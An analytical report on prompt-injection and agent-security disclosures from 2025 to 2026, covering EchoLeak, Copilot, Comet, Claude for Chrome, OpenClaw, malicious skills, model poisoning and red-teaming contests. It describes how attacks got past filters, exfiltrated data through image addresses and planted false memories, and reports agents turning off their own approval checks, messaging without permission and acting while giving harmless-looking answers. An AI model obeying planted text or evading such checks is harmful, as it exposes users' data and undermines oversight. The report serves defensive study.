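In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft controlled every part of the product and had already built defences against this kind of leak.

The attack began with an email to an employee, who did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained internal data, and the employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The attack used the same image leak as in 2023 and, unlike Rehberger's 2024 attack on the same product, needed no click.

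Microsoft had filters for planted instructions and outside links, and a list of trusted sites for images. Aim Labs worded the email so that the first filter missed it, found a link format that the second missed, and sent the data to an outside server through a Microsoft service on the trusted list. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, assigned it CVE-2025-32711 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and said that it had affected no customers.

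### August 2025: a report every day

Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025 under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, listed the targets through mid-August: ChatGPT, Codex, Anthropic's MCP servers, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Most of these are coding agents, which read the files in a software project and can change them or run commands.

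GitHub Copilot normally asked for approval before running a command on the developer's computer, but it could also edit the settings file that controlled whether it had to ask. Text planted in a project could make it turn off approvals and then run an attacker's commands. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. The model could still mistake planted text for the user's instructions, but it could no longer easily turn off the approval requirement.

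Rehberger published prompt injection flaws in the products of eight makers within about two weeks, although the testing took longer. His series makes it hard to blame one careless company, but it doesn't show what share of all agents were vulnerable, because he chose the products and published the attacks that worked. Coding agents also kept taking in text from strangers through new channels, such as the GitHub comments that Guan and the Johns Hopkins researchers used to attack three of them in 2026.

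The same month, the security company Zenity presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025) describes one that used hidden text in a document. If a user uploaded the document to ChatGPT for a summary, the text made ChatGPT search the user's connected Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords for programs, and send them out in an image address. Another attack planted false memories in ChatGPT that could affect later sessions.

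Zenity had similar results with business software. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked whole customer databases. Salesforce's Einstein redirected messages between a company and its customers to an attacker's address. Cursor leaked a developer's credentials after it used MCP to read a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work.

Zenity called these attacks "zero-click", meaning that the user only has to use the product normally, for example by uploading the file. OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches. According to Zenity, some other makers declined to act and called the behaviour "intended functionality". Reading tickets and opening files is what the makers advertised, but customers presumably did not intend to let people who write tickets control the agent.

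### Browsers that act for a signed-in user

An agentic browser has an AI agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops code on one website from reading another. Callahan, who writes for the news site Forkast, explains that agentic browsers give up this separation so that the agent can work across sites. The agent can read a stranger's forum post and then open the user's mailbox, which is already signed in.

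Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the account.

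Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it was incomplete. Further tests on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then tested Comet again and added a note that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave had a commercial interest in its rival's failures, but it gave dates and test results that Perplexity could have disputed.

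Two months later, Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* showed that text from strangers could make Comet read files on the user's computer. The attack arrives as an ordinary-looking calendar invitation for a job interview. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, text further down in the invitation, where few people would scroll, sends the agent to an outside website that presents opening local files as part of accepting. Comet finds a file of passwords, reads it and opens a web address that contains the contents, which sends them to whoever runs that site. Comet displayed a warning after the data had left in one run and no warning in another.

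A second attack used the password manager 1Password. If the user was signed in to it, the agent was too. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reports that the agent could extract secrets or change the user's passwords while giving harmless-looking answers. Zenity named the family of flaws PleaseFix.

Zenity Labs reported the problem with local files on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. The first fix did not fully work, according to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. Perplexity eventually changed the browser's code to block the agent from opening local files, whatever the model's output. Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that its attack no longer worked, and published its findings in March.

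Michael Bargury, Zenity's technical chief, said in Zenity Labs' announcement that PleaseFix "is not a bug" but a vulnerability inherent in agents. The repair suggests that he is only partly right. Perplexity couldn't stop the model from mistaking an invitation's text for its user's instructions, but it could decide that accepting a meeting never requires access to the user's hard drive. The remaining risk is harder to remove because an agent that accepts meetings must be able to read invitations and open websites, and Perplexity's agent could still do both after the repair. OpenAI, which also makes a browser, said in December 2025 that such flaws are unlikely ever to go away entirely.

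Zenity's researchers said they refined the attack by sending invitations between two of their own accounts and adjusting the text until it worked with many ordinary requests. An attacker can do the same, and Perplexity might be able to notice only during this repeated testing, since the real target would receive a single invitation. Zenity gave no success rate for the finished attack.

### Four findings in July 2026

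Four studies appeared within about ten days in July 2026. They have less in common than The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) suggested. The article argued that they revealed the same flaw, because in each case the model behaved properly and the failure lay in what surrounded it.

#### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. In late April 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw called ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from any script running on Anthropic's website, including scripts from other extensions. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said it was already working on the problem and released a fix on 6 May, which LayerX called partial.

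After the fix, other extensions could no longer give Claude any instruction they liked, but they could still start any of nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Manifold Security found that other extensions could start the tasks because Claude's extension did not check whether a click came from a person or a program. By default, the user would see a request for approval, but in a mode called "Act without asking" the task ran without one.

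Manifold reported this on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying that the still-open ClaudeBleed report covered the same problem. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded the extension's current version in July, eight releases later, and confirmed that the faulty code was still there. It found no CVE or advisory. The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension and allowed it to run on Anthropic's website. Users can reduce the risk by removing extensions with that access and leaving approvals on.

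Attackers could exploit this flaw without tricking the model. It was present regardless of which Anthropic model the extension used, and Manifold proposed a one-line fix.

#### An email that plants a memory

Personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in 2026, keep notes about their users between sessions. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether one email could add a false note. They trained a model to write such emails against a copy of a typical agent, then tested the emails on other agents.

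The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and later acted on it in a new session. They ran 56 test cases with one email each. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, 87.5% of attempts succeeded when the agent checked the mailbox on a schedule, and 75% when a user asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%, respectively.

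Five kinds of handwritten attack, of the sort outsiders had published for years, never succeeded against either of these models. A developer who tested only those attacks would have concluded the agent was safe. Special defences did not help much. One program that inspects incoming text for planted instructions missed about 92% of the emails.

In the tests where a user was present, the researchers tried asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. This cut the attack's success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 from 75% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in about two thirds of cases, but its report usually revealed the memory, so the user could remove it. The defence doesn't help when an agent works in the background, where the attack worked best, because nobody reads the report.

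The benchmark used a real mail server, but the researchers wrote the memories and the later questions, and a language model judged the results. The Next Web describes a further test through Gmail, in which the emails passed the normal spam filters and the agent saved the planted text more than half the time. Earlier work by Greshake and colleagues and by Rehberger had described this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues added success rates and a way to produce the emails automatically.

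#### A poisoned model and changing connectors

Katie Paxton-Fear, who works for the code-security company Semgrep, and two colleagues attacked the model itself. They trained an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on ten tainted examples. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even for prompts it had not seen in training. According to The Next Web, this took about an hour and cost less than £75, and larger models were easier to poison.

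David Kaplan, of the security firm Origin, built a model that stole data through an email tool without reading any malicious text, so filters on emails and web pages would not have detected the attack. His experiment shows that the attack is cheap, but it does not show how common such attacks are. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also explains that nobody can yet reliably work out what a model does by taking it apart, as they can with an ordinary program.

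The fourth study, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, tracked changes to connectors rather than demonstrating an attack. It covered 2,517 connectors, which link the two assistants to services such as Slack and Dropbox, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In that time, 931 of them changed. Their makers added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools that could create, edit or delete it. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, four of which could destroy data.

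Most of these changes were probably ordinary improvements, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors them. But the number of changes makes it harder to stop the rug pulls that Invariant had described a year earlier. A client that refused every changed description would constantly block legitimate updates, and users who had to approve each change would soon stop reading the descriptions and could easily miss an attacker's.

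### Five browsers in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Zenity returned to Black Hat and extended PleaseFix to five products: Claude for Chrome, Google's Gemini, Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge. Zenity calls the method intent collision, a name it had already used in March for the attack on Comet. The method is a form of indirect prompt injection, though Callahan called it a new class of vulnerability.

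But the consequences had become more serious. Notebookcheck reports that one email and a request to summarise the inbox were enough for an attacker to gain control of a user's Slack, X and Claude accounts through Claude for Chrome. The agent also sent out the contents of the user's Gmail and shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, a protection that was still an obstacle to Manifold's forged click. According to Callahan, some makers declined to patch their products.

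### Where the flaws lay

The table sets out the disclosures in order. For findings without a private report, it gives the date of publication.

| Finder | Product | Channel | Consequence | Report and fix | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs, start-up | Cursor, as an example of MCP clients | Tool description | Leaked credentials and SSH key; redirected email | Published 1 April 2025 | None in the notice |
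| Invariant Labs, start-up | GitHub's MCP server with Claude Desktop | Public issue | Private data in a public pull request | Published 26 May 2025 | GitHub could not fix it alone |
| Aim Labs, start-up | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Leak of internal data without a click | Reported January 2025; fixed May 2025 | Server fix and CVE |
| Brave, rival browser maker | Comet | Reddit comment | Leaked address and login code | Reported 25 July 2025; repeated fixes | Quick first fix, but incomplete |
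| Rehberger, independent | Ten products by mid-August | Various, including project files | Included unapproved commands | Published August 2025; Copilot fixed that month | CVE for Copilot |
| Zenity, security company (AgentFlayer) | ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Einstein, Cursor and others | Documents, emails, tickets | Leaked files, databases and credentials | Presented August 2025 | Some patched; others called it intended |
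| Zenity Labs, security company (PleaseFix) | Comet | Calendar invitation | Leaked local files | Reported 22 October 2025; fix confirmed 13 February 2026 | Rated critical; blocked file access |
| LayerX, security company | Claude for Chrome | Script from another extension | Control of the assistant | Reported 27 April 2026; partial fix 6 May | Already working on a fix |
| Manifold, security company | Claude for Chrome | Forged click from another extension | Access to mail, documents and calendar | Reported 21 May 2026; unfixed in mid-July | Closed as already covered |
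| Zhang and colleagues, academics | OpenClaw and similar agents | Email | Lasting false memory | Published July 2026 | No single maker |
| Paxton-Fear and colleagues, Semgrep | Open-weight model | Training examples | Insecure code | Published July 2026 | No maker involved |
| PromptArmor, security company | ChatGPT and Claude connectors | Updates by connector makers | No attack shown | Tracked May to June 2026 | Not a flaw report |
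| Zenity, security company | Five AI browsers | Emails, invitations, web pages | Data theft and account takeover | Presented 5 August 2026 | Some declined to patch |

In nine of the table's thirteen rows, an agent followed text from a stranger, and the products came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity, Salesforce and smaller companies. Security companies and start-ups found most of the flaws listed, a far larger share than in 2022 and 2023, when individuals with ordinary accounts made many of the best-known discoveries. Rehberger is the only independent researcher in the table.

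Finders also returned to others' published ideas. The image leak from 2023 reappeared in EchoLeak and AgentFlayer, and Manifold's finding concerned Anthropic's fix for the flaw LayerX had reported. Such reuse helps defenders, because a maker can test its own product for any published method. But similar attacks don't prove that one finder borrowed from another, since Samoilenko and Rehberger found the image leak independently.

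It is harder to say whether most of the flaws lay in the way products joined models, data and tools. PromptArmor reported no flaw, so twelve rows remain. The poisoned model is a clear exception, because its flaw was in the weights and would be present in any product that used it. The two flaws that LayerX and Manifold found clearly fit the description, since the extension accepted commands from the wrong source and a better model would not have prevented that.

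The other nine have two causes. The model failed to separate a stranger's text from its user's request, and the product gave it enough access for that failure to do harm. Makers fixed the second cause when they stopped Copilot from leaking data through images and Comet from opening local files. Because software changes could remove the danger, these were flaws in how the products connected the model to other software. The danger from the browser attacks of August 2026 is harder to remove this way, because an assistant that summarises mail and manages documents needs much of the access that the attacks used.

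The choice of model also mattered within the same product. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the simplest handwritten email planted a working false memory in 25% of cases when OpenClaw ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background, and in none when it ran Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's claim that the model worked correctly in each case is therefore wrong for at least the poisoned memories and the poisoned weights. Companies most often fixed flaws in the connections between components, which are also the easiest part of a commercial product for outsiders to test.

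## 2026: how outsiders examined the open-source agent OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes tasks through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can read files, run commands, control a browser and send messages in the user's name. Outsiders could read its code, suggest repairs and check them, as well as test the agent by using it. They could test Copilot and Comet only by using them, because Microsoft and Perplexity keep the code private.

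The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). CyberInsider reported that the number of running copies rose from 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of January. Willison noted that less than three months after Steinberger's first commit, 600 people had contributed code and the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub. A star is roughly a bookmark, so it measures interest more than use.

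### Default settings and skills

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reports that OpenClaw asked users before running dangerous commands but left them to set up a sandbox, a closed-off area where a command can't touch the rest of the computer. IMDA, a Singapore government body, wrote that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls. Fort, a founder of a company that uses AI to search code for flaws, noted in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the project changed its default in January from open access to approved contacts only. Fort also cited a count of over 42,000 copies exposed to the public internet, 93% of them open to attack in their default configuration.

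Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which they share on a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a folder containing instructions in ordinary language and sometimes scripts. OpenClaw puts the instructions into the model's prompt at the start of a session and gives them the same trust as the owner's instructions, much as MCP clients do with tool descriptions. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not check a signature when it installed a skill, so it couldn't verify who wrote the skill or whether someone had altered it.

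### One flaw from discovery to recheck

depthfirst, another company that searches code with AI, ran its system on OpenClaw's public code in January. The system flagged a combination of three steps, each of them harmless alone. OpenClaw's control page accepted a new address for the gateway, the program that connects the agent's parts. It then connected to that address at once and sent the user's access token, which works like a password. A malicious link could therefore deliver the token to a stranger.

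Mav Levin, a researcher at depthfirst, found that the gateway accepted connections from any website open in the user's browser. This second flaw extended the attack to copies that were not on the public internet. The stolen token also controlled the approval prompts and the sandbox, so an attacker could switch them off. If the user visited a malicious page even once, an attacker could take control of the computer without fooling the model.

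Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by making the control page ask the user before it connected to a new gateway. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the release to 30 January, a day later than the version number suggests. depthfirst published its account on 1 February, and the flaw entered the US government's vulnerability database the same day as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

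depthfirst learned that someone else had reported the same bug, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) links to a separate write-up by the security company Ethiack. Public code probably made this overlap more likely, though two people had also found ChatGPT's image leak within days of each other without seeing any code.

The January fix protected only the control page. Other parts of OpenClaw, including a tool the agent could call, also accepted a gateway address from outside and sent the token to it. An attacker could combine this ordinary bug with prompt injection, since planted text might cause the model to call the tool with the attacker's address. Suwansathit and colleagues show the faulty code and the repair, which made OpenClaw ignore the supplied address and use the one in its own settings. The flaw appears to be one of those that the security company Endor Labs disclosed in February.

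Once depthfirst published its post, anyone could search OpenClaw's code for every other place that handled a gateway address, though Endor Labs may not have started from that post. By contrast, Brave could recheck Perplexity's fixes to Comet only by running more attacks and seeing whether they worked.

### Who reported the flaws

Endor Labs reported six flaws. Three let an attacker make OpenClaw contact an address the attacker chose. In two others, OpenClaw didn't properly check that a message announcing a phone call or text came from the phone service. The sixth involved access to files through browser uploads. OpenClaw Hunt's *Six New Critical Vulnerabilities Patched* (2026) calls them all critical, but the scores it gives range from 6.5 to 7.6, and a critical rating normally starts at 9.

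Fort's company, AISLE, reported 15 of the 73 flaws that OpenClaw had published by mid-February, or 21%. The worst, with a severity score of 9.4, was in an add-on for voice calls. It was supposed to accept calls only from listed numbers, but it also let through callers with no caller ID, who could then use the agent's tools. AISLE's post is an advertisement, but it draws on the public credits in each advisory, which others can check.

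Those credits are the best available evidence of who found the flaws. There are 75 credits for the 73 flaws because some advisories credit more than one finder. AISLE has 15, five other GitHub accounts have between four and nine each, and everyone else shares 31. Account names don't always show whether a finder was a hobbyist or a company's employee. Still, no single organisation dominated, and Suwansathit and colleagues seem wrong to describe these 73 advisories as one coordinated audit.

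Vincent Koc's account came second, with nine credits. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Koc said that Steinberger had been ignoring him, "so I was like, how else can I get his attention? Security." Koc is now the project's chief architect.

Ordinary users also reported problems, often ones that reading the code would not reveal. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. One user's agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another's got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Akhond and colleagues did not verify these reports, and some may describe users' own setup mistakes.

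### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January the security company Koi Security began checking ClawHub. The company counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%, and disclosed its findings on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security company, Antiy, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

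The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to other services. Publishing them was easy because ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

One skill claimed to provide stock prices from Yahoo Finance. Its instructions said that the user first had to install a helper program, and the agent passed this on as if it were a normal requirement. The helper was malware stored on other websites, so a scan of the skill's own files would have found nothing to run. OpenClaw's rules on which commands the agent could run did not block the installation either, because the user ran the command. Someone reported the skill in a public issue on GitHub.

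Attackers could do this because the marketplace was open. A company that keeps its agent's code secret could have the same problem if it lets strangers publish add-ons without checking them.

By spring ClawHub was more than twenty times larger. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined all 66,157 skills that were public on 20 April. Automated analysis flagged 2,473 as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of the total, after running tests and reviewing the evidence by hand. The methods differ too much to compare this figure directly with Koi's 12%. On 15 July, the researchers could still identify only 23 of the 627 in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. This check doesn't show how long the others stayed up or how many people installed them.

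ClawHub now checks each skill with the malware service VirusTotal, a skill scanner from NVIDIA and five tests judged by a language model, which cover such matters as the credentials a skill uses (*Inside the Skill Market*, 2026). *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that the scanners disagree with one another. False alarms take up much of the moderators' time. Of the more than 700 cases they closed in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills had wrongly triggered the automatic warning. The checks also miss some malicious skills. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch, including two programs that steal data from Macs.

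A flaw in ClawHub's moderation system let four ordinary accounts hide any skill, even an official one, by reporting it, without a moderator's approval. The CVE-tracking site stack.watch lists this among several ClawHub flaws published in September 2026, after the maintainers had fixed them.

### Ordinary bugs and prompt injection

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all 470 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 April by which part of the system contained the flaw.

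| Where the flaw lay | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent's parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Code that carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

Prompt injection falls mainly in the row for text that the model reads, which has 11 advisories. In one case, OpenClaw copied information about a Slack channel into the model's standing instructions, so text from the channel could reach the model with the developer's authority. Some of the 28 advisories on plugins and skills also involve malicious instructions, but others are ordinary bugs in the installer. Even if all 28 counted as prompt injection, the two groups together would make up only 8.3% of all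 advisories.

Most of the other flaws are familiar software errors, and many are the same error repeated. For example, Telegram gives every account a permanent number and an optional username that its owner can later give up. OpenClaw's list of people allowed to command the agent accepted usernames, so if a trusted contact gave one up, whoever claimed it next could command the agent.

OpenClaw's developers had deliberately allowed usernames in the lists of approved people, to make setup easier, and had written an automated test to confirm that usernames worked. The fix reversed the test, which now passes only if OpenClaw refuses a username. The maintainers also wrote a tool to convert the usernames in old lists to numeric IDs, since the update would otherwise have locked out people whom users had approved. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same confusion between a changeable name and a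 permanent identity in 13 advisories, covering Discord, Matrix, iMessage and other apps. Because the connections to these apps shared no code for checking identity, different programmers could repeat the mistake in each one.

Akhond and colleagues got a higher figure from different material, combining their 162 Reddit posts with 180 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. They identified 521 instances of weaknesses, of which 35.3% were failures of access control, 18.4% exposure of private data and 16.7% "injection". But their injection category includes ordinary failures to check input as well as prompt injection. The Reddit posts mostly described prompt injection, while the GitHub issues more often described missing checks.

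Both studies support the conclusion that most reported flaws were ordinary bugs. They don't show that prompt injection was a small danger, because a model's tendency to obey planted text may produce no advisories, while one identity mistake repeated in 13 places can produce 13. Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted false memories in OpenClaw using emails that didn't depend on any of these bugs.

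### What the total measures

stack.watch counts 638 CVEs for OpenClaw's products in 2026, of which it lists 608 under the agent itself. The newest entries are from 26 September, and the average severity is 6.8. The total exceeds the 529 vulnerabilities that *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* covered across 77 projects. OpenClaw had serious weaknesses, but it is hard to believe that it was worse than 77 other projects put together.

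People looking for flaws chose OpenClaw because it was famous, its code was free to read, and AI tools could search all of that code cheaply. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger wrote that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". An obscure agent may have no CVEs only because nobody has examined it, and companies can fix flaws on their own servers without publishing anything.

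Steinberger's figures show how many reports never became part of the total. Between 10 January and 30 April the project received 1,309, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Reports that claimed a critical flaw were the least reliable, with 95 of 109 rejected. According to Steinberger, typical bad reports complained that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose, or that someone who already has the access token can do harm. (The flood of AI-written reports, which also affected other open-source projects, made this worse.)

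The maintainers judge reports about their own product, so the number of invalid reports depends on what they count as a flaw. Their security policy assumes that each agent serves one trusted person. In February the paper *Agents of Chaos* described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and got them to fail badly. Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access without a sandbox. He also argued that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust is also sharing its tools, and that this is "not a hidden auth bug". His criticism of the experiment is fair, but it won't reassure someone who has added the agent to a group chat.

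Advisories are being published less often. The counts from Suwansathit and colleagues work out to about 12 a day in the second half of February and five a day from March to mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 advisories by 15 May, which implies about four a day from mid-April. The fall is consistent with Steinberger's claim that the software has become harder to break, but also with people losing interest once the easiest flaws had been found.

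### Open code for defenders and attackers

The best evidence that openness helped is how quickly some flaws were fixed after they were found. AISLE found and reported its 15 flaws in about two weeks, and all 15 had fixes by the end of that time, though others it had reported were still open. Perplexity took nearly four months to stop Comet from opening local files, and OpenAI took eight months to begin fixing the image leak. However, these were different kinds of flaw, and AISLE helped write the fixes, which an outsider can't do for Comet or ChatGPT.

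A proper comparison would need repair times for all of OpenClaw's advisories, which none of the studies described here measured. The public record is also incomplete, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* could not identify the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of the 602 advisories.

For most of the other advisories, the researchers found the fix and downloaded the version of the code just before it. This gave them the vulnerable code for 446 advisories, which they used to build a benchmark. An attacker could do the same and then look for people who had not updated. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer at once because the fix was on its own servers, but OpenClaw runs on users' machines, so each copy has to be updated. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, over 15,000 of which attackers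 could take over through known flaws. Public fixes make an attacker's work easier, but secrecy would not have protected those copies for long, since a determined attacker can also compare two versions of a closed program.

The OpenClaw project gave contributors badges that showed how many of their changes it had accepted. Koc said that some people copied other contributors' proposed changes and submitted them as their own to earn badges and look trustworthy. Someone with a good enough reputation might get a harmful change past a busy reviewer, though Koc did not say that this had happened.

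Akhond and colleagues collected 543 suggestions from Reddit comments on how users could protect themselves. Of these, 27% were to give the agent less access. One user suggested a separate GitHub token that only lets the agent propose code changes. Another 17% were to run the agent in isolation from the rest of the computer. These measures limit the damage from both ordinary bugs and prompt injection, but users have to know about them and accept some inconvenience.

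### From one maintainer to a foundation

In February 2026 OpenClaw had no bug bounty programme and no dedicated security team, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026). Steinberger made the releases alone. He wrote that he used to stop everything to reproduce and fix the problem when a security report came in, but this became impossible with fifteen reports a day.

The maintainers first wrote a policy defining what counted as a flaw, so that they could cite it when closing bad reports. They added automatic scanners that check each change before it becomes part of the program, and an AI tool to sort incoming issues. They also moved features out of the core into plugins, which leaves less code for an attacker to reach in a basic installation. Some fixes broke features that people used at home, and Steinberger admitted that most of the hardening dealt with threats from shared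 use that most users never face.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February, and OpenClaw began its move to an independent foundation. By the summer the foundation was a registered US non-profit with its first full-time staff, including six engineers, according to *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* on OpenClaw's website. Most of the other maintainers still had day jobs. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub, Red Hat contributed a core maintainer, and GitHub provided security training through a fund for open-source projects. OpenAI donated money, access to its models and a tool that finds and fixes flaws. The project calls itself independent, though OpenAI is a major donor and employs Steinberger, who makes the project's technical decisions.

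OpenAI's support also led to a professional audit under one of its programmes. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the code with AI tools and human reviewers and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. One flaw let an agent continue a long task with access that its owner had already withdrawn. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) says that the maintainers fixed everything that needed action before publishing the results in September. The lack of critical findings after months of public scrutiny is encouraging, though an audit covers only the version the auditors saw.

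Companies that build on OpenClaw can add new flaws. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs the agent along with a more secure environment for running it. In August, Waqas (2026) reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a mistake in NemoClaw's network settings let a malicious website reach the AI model on the user's computer and plant lasting instructions there.

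People still disagree about the default settings. When the maintainers restricted which files the agent could reach, users complained, and Steinberger told GitHub that balancing convenience against safety is often hard. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, has a sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. The new version also lets several people share a session with one agent, although Steinberger had defended the project's security by saying that each agent should serve one trusted person.

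## Public attack competitions, 2023 to 2026

The number of published flaws in OpenClaw depended on how many people looked and what they chose to report. Reports of attacks on closed products are also selective. A researcher who hijacks a browser shows the attempt that worked and seldom says how many failed, so readers can't tell whether the attack works every time or once in a thousand tries. Competition organisers give everyone the same simulated agents to attack, log every attempt, including the failures, and pay for successes.

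### Fixed targets, automatic judges and prizes

A contest starts with a set of scenarios, each specifying the user's request, the agent's tools, where the attacker's text will appear and which harmful action counts as a success. Because everyone attacks the same targets, the organiser can combine the results of hundreds of strangers, many of whom would never have written a report.

Software does most of the judging because people could not read a million conversations. It also returns results immediately, so contestants can revise a failed attack and try again.

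Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, ran most of the contests described here. Its 2025 terms required contestants to give the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share every entry for any purpose. Contestants could not share their attacks until the company had awarded the prizes.

CAISI helped analyse one of Gray Swan's contests. It values such contests because contestants, unlike a fixed list of old attacks, keep adapting to their targets as real attackers do.

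In 2023, HackAPrompt invited people around the world to attack language models. Later work, including *GPT-Red* (2026), still cites the resulting paper, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. *GPT-Red* reran one of Gray Swan's contests with an automated red-teamer.

Also in 2023, the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker conference held a Generative Red Team event. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, a task list that probably comes from this event, includes tasks such as getting a model to produce economic misinformation or to call some groups of people less valuable than others. These tasks concern the text a chatbot writes, while the later contests also tested the actions of agents.

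Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, was still mainly about chatbots. The company counted 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled in an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, he said, but a clever contestant could usually break them within about a day.

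Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest was closer than earlier contests to the attacks that outside researchers were publishing. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), each contestant played an attacker who could email a user. The attacker tried to make the user's assistant, which could read and send mail, act without the user's permission. Contestants had to get past specific defences as well as the model. In all, 839 people submitted 208,095 different attacks.

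### The Agent Red Teaming challenge of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger contest against agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break one of its rules, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

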